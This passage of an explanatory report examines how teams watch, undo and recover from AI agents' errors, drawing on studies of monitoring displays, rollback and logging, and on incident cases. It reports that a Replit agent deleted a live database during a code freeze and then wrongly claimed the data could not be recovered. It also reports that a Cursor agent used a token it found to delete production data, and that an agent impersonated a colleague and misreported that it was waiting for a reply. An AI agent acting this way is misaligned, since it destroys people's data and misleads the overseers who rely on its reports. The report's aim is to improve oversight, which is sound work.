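Whether people accept such labels will depend partly on how their colleagues view AI use. For *AI Hasn't Fixed Teamwork, But It Shifted Collaborative Culture*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 members of a software organisation in 2023 and ten of them again in 2025. By the second round, being open about using AI had become a sign of professionalism. In a team like that, people would disclose their AI use anyway, and a label does it for them. Where colleagues look down on AI text, people might approve it quickly to remove the colour.

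### What visibility costs

All these features can interrupt people. A team that sees everything its agents do may have little time left for its own work, and the checks and comments in earlier examples already took up some of that time.

Among people, awareness often prevents interruptions. Gutwin and Greenberg give the example of traders in a financial dealing room, who watch their colleagues out of the corner of an eye and time a remark for just after somebody has swallowed a mouthful of lunch. Without that awareness, they would have to interrupt without knowing whether it was a good moment. The traders also choose when to look, whereas a notification arrives whether or not its recipient is ready. A display that people can glance at should therefore be less disruptive than one that sends them messages.

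Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Sidekick*, measured this with 30 people. In eight-minute sessions, each participant solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet in the background. The researchers had told the agent to put two errors into every column. Participants followed its progress in one of three ways:

- **Chat:** they opened a window with the agent's written messages.
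- **Text display:** they had the chat, plus a small window that always stayed visible and summarised what the agent was doing.
- **Sidekick:** the small window also showed a picture of the agent's screen and changed colour when the agent seemed to be in trouble. When participants went back to the agent, it paused while they got a spoken or written summary with a replay of its actions.

| Average per session | Chat | Text display | Sidekick |
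|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the spreadsheet | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Times the person switched between tasks | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds spent on each check of the agent | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Reported workload | 53.0 | 56.5 | 54.1 |

With Sidekick, people left about half as many errors as with the chat. The other differences in the table and the differences in arithmetic scores aren't statistically significant. So in this experiment, people became more aware of the agent's mistakes without giving noticeably less attention to the arithmetic. However, Sidekick's lead over the plain chat on the total score for both tasks was not quite significant.

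The text display was visible but did not help. People found it impossible to read the text and calculate at the same time. Its colour never changed, which one participant said "made it seem everything was fine". Engineers found the same problem of constant reassurance in automatic systems that are nearly always right.

Sidekick's colours have a similar weakness. A second AI model compares the screen before and after each action with what the user asked for. The window turns yellow after more than three errors in a row, orange after more than six and red after more than eight, when Sidekick also pauses the agent. This is a good way to find a stuck agent, but two wrong scores in a column wouldn't turn the window yellow by themselves. The summaries and replays may therefore have done more to reduce errors than the colours, even though 21 participants praised the colours. If an agent announced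 the refund feature at noon, as the old checklist said, its window would probably stay green.

Participants also had a strong incentive to check. They lost 12 points for a wrong score and earned only 3 for a correct one. Chang and colleagues set the penalty this high because people in early trials overlooked errors when it was smaller. Still, some participants found Sidekick too busy. One preferred the plain chat and wanted only a simple colour on request.

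Summaries worked well in the Sidekick experiment but badly in DocuTeam, where 18 of the 20 participants barely read them. This may be because Sidekick's users had been away doing arithmetic and needed to catch up before they could do anything, while DocuTeam's users had the full discussion in front of them and wanted to follow how the argument developed. A summary is probably worth reading after an absence, but not when the original is short and at hand.

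The table compares the main features by what they reveal, what they demand, and who has tried them in these studies.

| Feature | What it reveals | What it costs in attention | Tested with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress display | What the agent is doing now, and where | Little for a glance, but a lot if people keep watching, as CLEO's users often did | Single users |
| Summary | What has changed since the person last looked | A minute or so of reading or listening, which people skip if they don't feel they need it | Single users |
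| Alert | That something may be wrong, though often not what | An interruption each time, including for false alarms | Single users |
| Marker of AI authorship | Which text came from an agent, and sometimes whether anyone has approved it | Very little, because people see it only when they reach the text | 14 teams, for one week |
| Editable plan | What the agent will do next, and which steps belong to a person | The effort of reading and revising the plan before and during the work | Single users |

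Results from single users may not carry over to teams, especially for alerts. In the Sidekick experiment, the alert always reached the one person who could act on it. If Maya's whole team gets the alert, four people stop work for one problem, and each may assume someone else will deal with it, as happened with Team Agent's emoji. If only Maya gets it, nobody responds while she is on holiday. A team alert therefore needs a named recipient, a substitute, and a way for the recipient to show the others that they are handling it.

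Research on shared use is also scarce in related fields. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (Stähle, Jansen op de Haar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 90 systems in which people and software analyse data together, and found only two that involved several stakeholders. It suggests letting people tell the software when they are available, which would reduce the load on them. Most of the displays described here show people what the agent is doing but don't let them do this. If Tom could tell the agent that he was in the middle of a difficult test, it could hold a minor question until he finished.

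People also need different amounts of detail. Some of the designers who used CLEO wanted to see every operation when a lot depended on the result, while others wanted only the milestones so they could get on with their own work. Son and colleagues propose that agents adjust the level of detail to the person and the stage of the task, but they haven't yet tested this. In a team, colleagues would need different levels of detail at the same moment. Luis needs to hear that the release has moved but not that the agent has just changed a file, while Tom needs to hear about the file because he is about to test it.

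## Which design features help a team recover from an agent's error?

A team that can see what its agent is doing will catch some mistakes early, but it will catch others only after somebody has relied on them, when restoring the file is no longer enough.

### Seven steps to a full recovery

Suppose that Maya's team is going to a conference and keeps a shared spreadsheet of what to order, including 40 T-shirts. An agent finds last year's attendance list, takes it for this year's and changes the 40 to 50. Tom multiplies the 50 by a price of $12, types the total into the sheet and orders $600 worth of shirts. A full recovery has seven steps:

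1. **Detect the error.** Priya notices that only 40 people have signed up.
2. **Stop the agent.** Maya pauses it before it uses the same list to order lunch.
3. **Find what it changed.** It changed the number of shirts and also the number of name badges.
4. **Reverse the changes.** Priya puts both numbers back.
5. **Find who relied on them.** Tom ordered the shirts, and Luis has told the finance department to expect a bill for $600.
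6. **Tell those people.** Tom asks the supplier for a smaller order, and Luis corrects the figure he gave.
7. **Restore a shared account of the work.** Everyone now knows that the team needs 40 shirts for $480. Maya labels the old list as last year's, so that neither the agent nor a colleague makes the same mistake next week.

The steps don't always come in this sequence. If Tom is about to place the order, somebody should warn him before anyone looks for the agent's other changes.

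Software usually helps only with reversing an error, and for agents even that help is rare. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of agents that keep memory over time, found a way to roll back an agent's actions in only 27 of 435 works. That count combines three abilities: correcting a fact in the agent's memory, unwinding a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment, which is the rarest and most important of the three.

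### Undo in a shared document

When several people edit a document, the software needs a rule for whose change "undo" reverses. Global undo reverses the most recent change by anybody, while local undo reverses the most recent change by the person who presses the button. Selective undo lets people choose an earlier change and reverse only that one. *Just Undo It*, a 2024 study of undo in shared virtual reality, credits selective undo to Atul Prakash and Michael Knister, who developed it in the early 1990s.

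Stewen and Kleppmann (2024), in *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers*, tested six popular programs, including Google Sheets, Excel Online and the design program Figma. Five used local undo, which reverses the user's own last change. The sixth, the whiteboard program Miro, blocks undo on an item once somebody else has changed it. Stewen and Kleppmann think designers avoid global undo, which reverses the latest change by anyone, because people often can't see what their colleagues are doing. With global undo, if Priya presses undo while Tom is typing on another page, Tom loses a sentence for no obvious reason and Priya sees nothing happen.

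Local undo works well for people who notice their own slips, but poorly for an agent's mistakes. Priya found the wrong number, but her undo button reverses only her own edits. Undoing the agent's edit on its behalf can also destroy a correction. Suppose Tom had already changed the agent's 50 to 42 because two speakers also need shirts. In the programs with local undo, reversing the agent's last edit restores the cell's value from before that edit, so the cell would return to 40 and Tom's 42 would be lost.

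Another problem is that later work may depend on the change, as in the T-shirt order. The table shows what each kind of reversal would leave behind.

| What the team reverses | Quantity in the sheet | Total in the sheet | Order with the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | $600 | $600 |
| Every change since the agent's edit | 40 | Blank | $600 |
| Only the agent's edit | 40 | $600 | $600 |
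| The agent's edit and its effect on the total | 40 | $480 | $600 |
| All of that, and Tom changes the order | 40 | $480 | $480 |

Undoing everything deletes Tom's work, which may include a delivery address and other entries unrelated to the mistake. Undoing only the agent's edit leaves a sheet that lists 40 shirts at $12 each for a total of $600. At least somebody might notice that those numbers don't match, whereas 50 shirts for $600 looked correct.

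*Baseline* (2025), which describes a system for tracking versions of data, sets a demanding standard for selective undo. The result should be what "would have happened" if nobody had made the unwanted change but everybody had still made the later ones. By that standard, the total should be $480. If Tom had entered a formula, the spreadsheet would produce that figure automatically. But he used a calculator and typed 600, so the software has no record that the 600 came from the 50.

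Even perfect records wouldn't show what Tom would have done with only 40 shirts to buy. He might have gone to another supplier because the order was too small for a bulk discount. Software can list the cells that depend on a number, but somebody has to ask Tom how it affected his decisions.

Recovery is harder when several agents share a workspace. *ACRFence* (2026), a paper on what goes wrong when people restore an agent to an earlier state, collects problems that users of 12 agent systems reported. Its entry for the coding program Cursor describes an undo that also reversed the work of unrelated agents.

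### Returning an agent to a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state that it can return to. An agent has to restore its files and its record of the conversation together, because the two must match. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves both at every step. When the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and the conversation, adds the note, and lets the agent try again.

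They tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that the agent had to meet at the same time. The table shows the results with GPT-5.4, including those for versions of the system with one part removed.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Restores the conversation but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores the files but not the conversation | 65.9% |
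| Restores both but leaves out the note | 51.2% |

Two of the incomplete versions did worse than no rewinding. When the system restored only the conversation, the agent kept working with files that its abandoned attempt had changed, but it had no record of the changes. A team that only partly recovers from an error can also end up with a record that no longer matches the work.

One task shows why the full version helped. The agent had to repair a software library and catalogue its test files, six of which were broken on purpose. A wrong setting overwrote those six files with working ones. An agent that carried on tried to recreate the broken files but couldn't match the originals. An agent that started from scratch each time kept losing its repairs and failed after 26 restarts. The agent that could rewind went back to just before the mistake, kept its repairs, and met all ten requirements.

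Zhuang and colleagues also had the agent resume 50 failed attempts from where it had stopped. It completed 30% of them with rewinding and 8% without. On a second set of tasks, the gain was much smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

The agent in these tests had help that teams rarely get. After each submission, a program reported the first requirement the agent had failed to meet, so the agent didn't have to detect the error itself. It was also the only one editing the files. The system restores the whole folder, so a colleague editing there would presumably lose their changes, as with global undo.

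### When the agent repeats the mistake

Restoring an earlier state doesn't correct what caused the error. If Maya returns the agent to a checkpoint from before it edited the T-shirts, the agent will probably read the same old list and write 50 again.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined the records of 95 failed runs by groups of agents. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough for recovery in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have restarted with the same fault.

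The agents also made little use of the evidence they had. In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In 29 runs, an agent or a checking tool flagged a problem. The agents responded to problems in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but they never completely removed the false belief or faulty plan. They typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the problem soon returned in another form.

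All 95 runs had failed, so they can't show how often agents correct their own mistakes. A Claude model also classified the errors. In the 88 runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, the model placed the start of the error within one step of it 59% of the time. People haven't yet checked its other judgements. Still, the pattern suggests that after any correction, a team could usefully ask whether the agent has changed only its answer or also the assumption that led to it.

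Recovering from an error takes more cleanup when the agent has long-term memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a complete rollback has to prevent the agent from reloading the abandoned conversation and undo anything the agent wrote to memory along the way. Otherwise, the spreadsheet could be right while the agent's notes still gave the attendance as 50.

### What a log has to record

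A team needs a searchable log to find what an agent changed. For each action, the log should give the old and new values, the time, the person who asked, and the document the agent relied on. With the document recorded, Priya could look up every change that came from the old attendance list and find the name badges in a minute. The software has to record all this when the agent acts, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards.

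Important entries can be hard to find in a long log. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of the 201 events in the log, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything for other people. A log that listed such outside effects separately would let a colleague find both immediately. According to Wang and colleagues, agent software often doesn't record which outside effects have already happened.

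Finding who relied on a change is harder, because people can use a number without editing anything. Luis, for example, read the total and passed it on by phone. Software could record everyone who opened the sheet, but colleagues who already felt watched by Team Agent would then have more reason to feel that way. The record would also list many people who only glanced at the sheet. It is less intrusive to post the correction where everyone who uses the sheet will see it, so that people who relied on the old number can speak up.

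### Actions that a team can only make up for

Restoring an agent to a checkpoint can't unsend an email it has already sent. Zhuang and colleagues' system can't undo requests to other websites or services, though it doesn't resend those from before the checkpoint. With other systems, restoring an agent can lead it to repeat an action. *ACRFence* gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes. Software restores the agent to a point before the transfer, and the agent sends the money again, so Bob gets $1,000. The bank could have spotted the duplicate if the agent had reused the payment's reference number, as an ordinary program would have, but the agent makes up a new one.

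When an agent's action cannot be undone, the team can only compensate by taking a second action that makes up for the first as far as possible.

| What the agent did | How the team can compensate | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed customers | Send a correction to the same people | Some have already acted on the first email |
| Paid somebody | Ask for the money back | The recipient may refuse or take weeks |
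| Ordered goods | Cancel the order or return the extra goods | Delivery costs |
| Shared a private file | Withdraw access | People have read or copied it |

Compensation nearly always involves other people, so it takes more coordination than a reversal. It can also go wrong. If the agent told every customer at noon that they could claim refunds in the app, the correction should go only to those who received that message, because it would confuse everyone else.

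Stopping a mistaken action before it goes out is much easier than correcting it afterward. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that agents made fewer irreversible mistakes when software held their external actions in a queue for checking. Such actions are among the "consequential moments" at which Lindley and colleagues would have an agent stop and check. If the announcement had waited in a queue for ten minutes, Luis could have deleted one draft instead of writing to every customer.

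### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose service builds software from users' descriptions. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the app's live database. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then wrote that it had run commands without permission.

The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway, and the AI Incident Database quotes the post that followed: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." If Lemkin had believed the agent, the data would have stayed lost. A team can start from an agent's account of its own error, but should check it against the logs and the backup system.

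A worse case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car rental firms. Its founder described it in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the system when it had a problem with a password or key. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything. The agent's command deleted the live data, and apparently the backups too, in nine seconds.

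The team's recovery went roughly like this:

- **Detecting and stopping:** Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. There was nothing left to stop.
- **Finding what was gone:** More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.
- **Reversing:** PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old.
- **Helping those who relied on it:** On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.
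- **Restoring a shared account:** Some newer firms no longer existed in the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them. Crane expected this to take weeks to sort out.

Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but when a program sent the same command, the volume was deleted immediately. The deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable, but Railway also kept separate disaster backups. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

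Once PocketOS had its original database back, somebody presumably still had to combine it with the old backup and the weekend of bookings that people had rebuilt by hand.

Crane and Railway agree on the main facts, although Crane was angry and had a business to defend, and Railway was explaining its own failure while promoting its products for agents. Crane's agent had been given written instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked, and Lemkin's agent was under a freeze, but neither instruction prevented the deletion. In both cases the data survived because of a backup or rollback system that the agent had not destroyed.

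### Recovery during an outage

In the PocketOS case, the people who needed the data, the people who could recover it and the people at the rental desks worked for different organisations. Coordinating them was a large part of the recovery. Laura Maguire studied this kind of coordination among engineers who respond to software outages. She examined 62 cases at four organisations over three years, according to USENIX's *The Secret Lives of SREs*.

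*Managing the Hidden Costs of Coordination*, her 2019 article for ACM Queue, opens with one outage:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:22 | A user asks in a chat channel whether others are getting errors, and 40 soon reply that they are. An engineer opens an incident. |
| 9:23 | Five engineers are checking logs and displays. |
| 9:25 | The team sends its first notice to users. |
| Within seven minutes | The engineers have suggested eight causes and ruled out five. |
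| Within ten minutes | Ten people are responding, and they have contacted the support teams of three other services. |

The team told users about the problem before it knew the cause, partly to protect itself, since the service had more than 77,000 users and every report took up somebody's attention. A team recovering from an agent's error might likewise post "Don't use the shirt numbers until we've checked them" before it knows which numbers are wrong.

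Bringing in another engineer also creates work. Somebody has to work out which skills are missing, find who is free, contact them, wait, give them access and explain what has happened so far. This is little trouble on a quiet day, but during an outage it falls on the people who are busiest. Newcomers who ask for an explanation interrupt the work, so experts sometimes move to a private channel where they can think, and everybody else loses track of what they are doing. Maguire considers this a sensible response to overload. She would let the small groups form and connect their progress to the main effort instead of banning them.

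Many organisations appoint an incident commander, one person who directs everybody else. Maguire thinks this can work for routine trouble, but that the commander tends to become a bottleneck when an outage escalates. The commander must follow the technical details closely enough to make decisions while tracking who is doing what, and falls behind on both. So the named owner of an agent shouldn't have to run the recovery alone. Maya can pause the agent and look through its log while Luis deals with customers and Tom calls the supplier.

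An agent could plausibly help engineers who join a response late by keeping a short, current summary of which causes the others have ruled out, so they don't have to scroll through the chat to find out. But Maguire also found that tools shift coordination work onto people, who have to set them up, maintain them and make allowances for what the tools can't interpret. If the summary wrongly lists a cause as ruled out, the newcomer may never investigate it. Neither the rollback tests nor the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied included human responders, so they can't show whether an agent makes a team's response faster or just adds another participant to keep informed.

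### Separate permissions for agents

Permissions limit the damage a team may have to repair after an agent's error. After Team Agent made cascading edits that people couldn't easily undo, Qadri and colleagues recommended that software treat agents as a separate kind of member, with their own permissions and visible marks on their actions. A separate identity also helps with recovery, because a team can then look up every change the agent made on a particular morning.

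The PocketOS case shows how easily a token can end up with overly broad permissions. Crane wrote that every Railway token had complete authority. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the website didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest route gave a token too much access. A busy person will probably take the easiest route, so the default should be a token that can do only the job at hand.

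Crane also argued that the system receiving the command has to enforce the limits, because an agent can read an instruction and still break it. Withholding a permission works however the agent interprets its task. The limits also have to cover every route to the same action. Railway had already built a delay for people who used its website, but the agent sent its command by a route that the delay didn't cover.

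### Giving an agent more freedom in stages

Under staged autonomy, an agent starts with a few low-risk jobs and gets more freedom as it proves reliable. Several of Team Agent's users wanted this, and one compared it to giving a junior employee easy tasks first. Some teams set this up themselves. One treated the agent as a new hire and kept its work inside the team's own chats, where colleagues could correct any mistakes. Another used it only in what a member called "walled garden" situations.

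The comparison with a junior employee has limits. If a new colleague handles difficult debugging well, people can reasonably trust them not to tag a vice-president in 16 bugs. But one of Team Agent's users pointed out that agents can be excellent at debugging and still get social norms wrong. An agent's good record at one kind of work is therefore weak evidence of how it will do at another. A team should extend the agent's freedom one type of action at a time, and be ready to withdraw some of it when the supplier changes the model.

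The main objection is that restrictions slow down useful work, and some evidence supports it. Zhuang and colleagues also tested a setup where a second AI model reviewed every action before it ran and rejected any that looked unsafe. With GPT-5.4, the agent completed markedly fewer tasks than it did without a reviewer. With a smaller model, the review made little difference. Tighter limits on Team Agent would probably also have kept it from finding an obscure bug.

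This is a good argument against requiring approval for every action, but a weaker one against restricting the few that are hard to reverse. Suppose an agent on Maya's team takes 200 actions a week. Spending a minute on each approval would take somebody 3 hours and 20 minutes, and by Wednesday they would probably be approving actions without reading them. If only six of the actions are hard to reverse, they can spend five minutes on each and finish in half an hour. The other 194 can go ahead without approval if the log lets the team find and undo them.

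A delay can require even less work. Railway waits 48 hours before a deletion becomes final, so nobody has to do anything unless something has gone wrong, and few people urgently need their data deleted. The same wait wouldn't work for an outage notice, which has to reach users within minutes. Maya's team could hold the agent's routine announcements for ten minutes and let Luis release an urgent one immediately.
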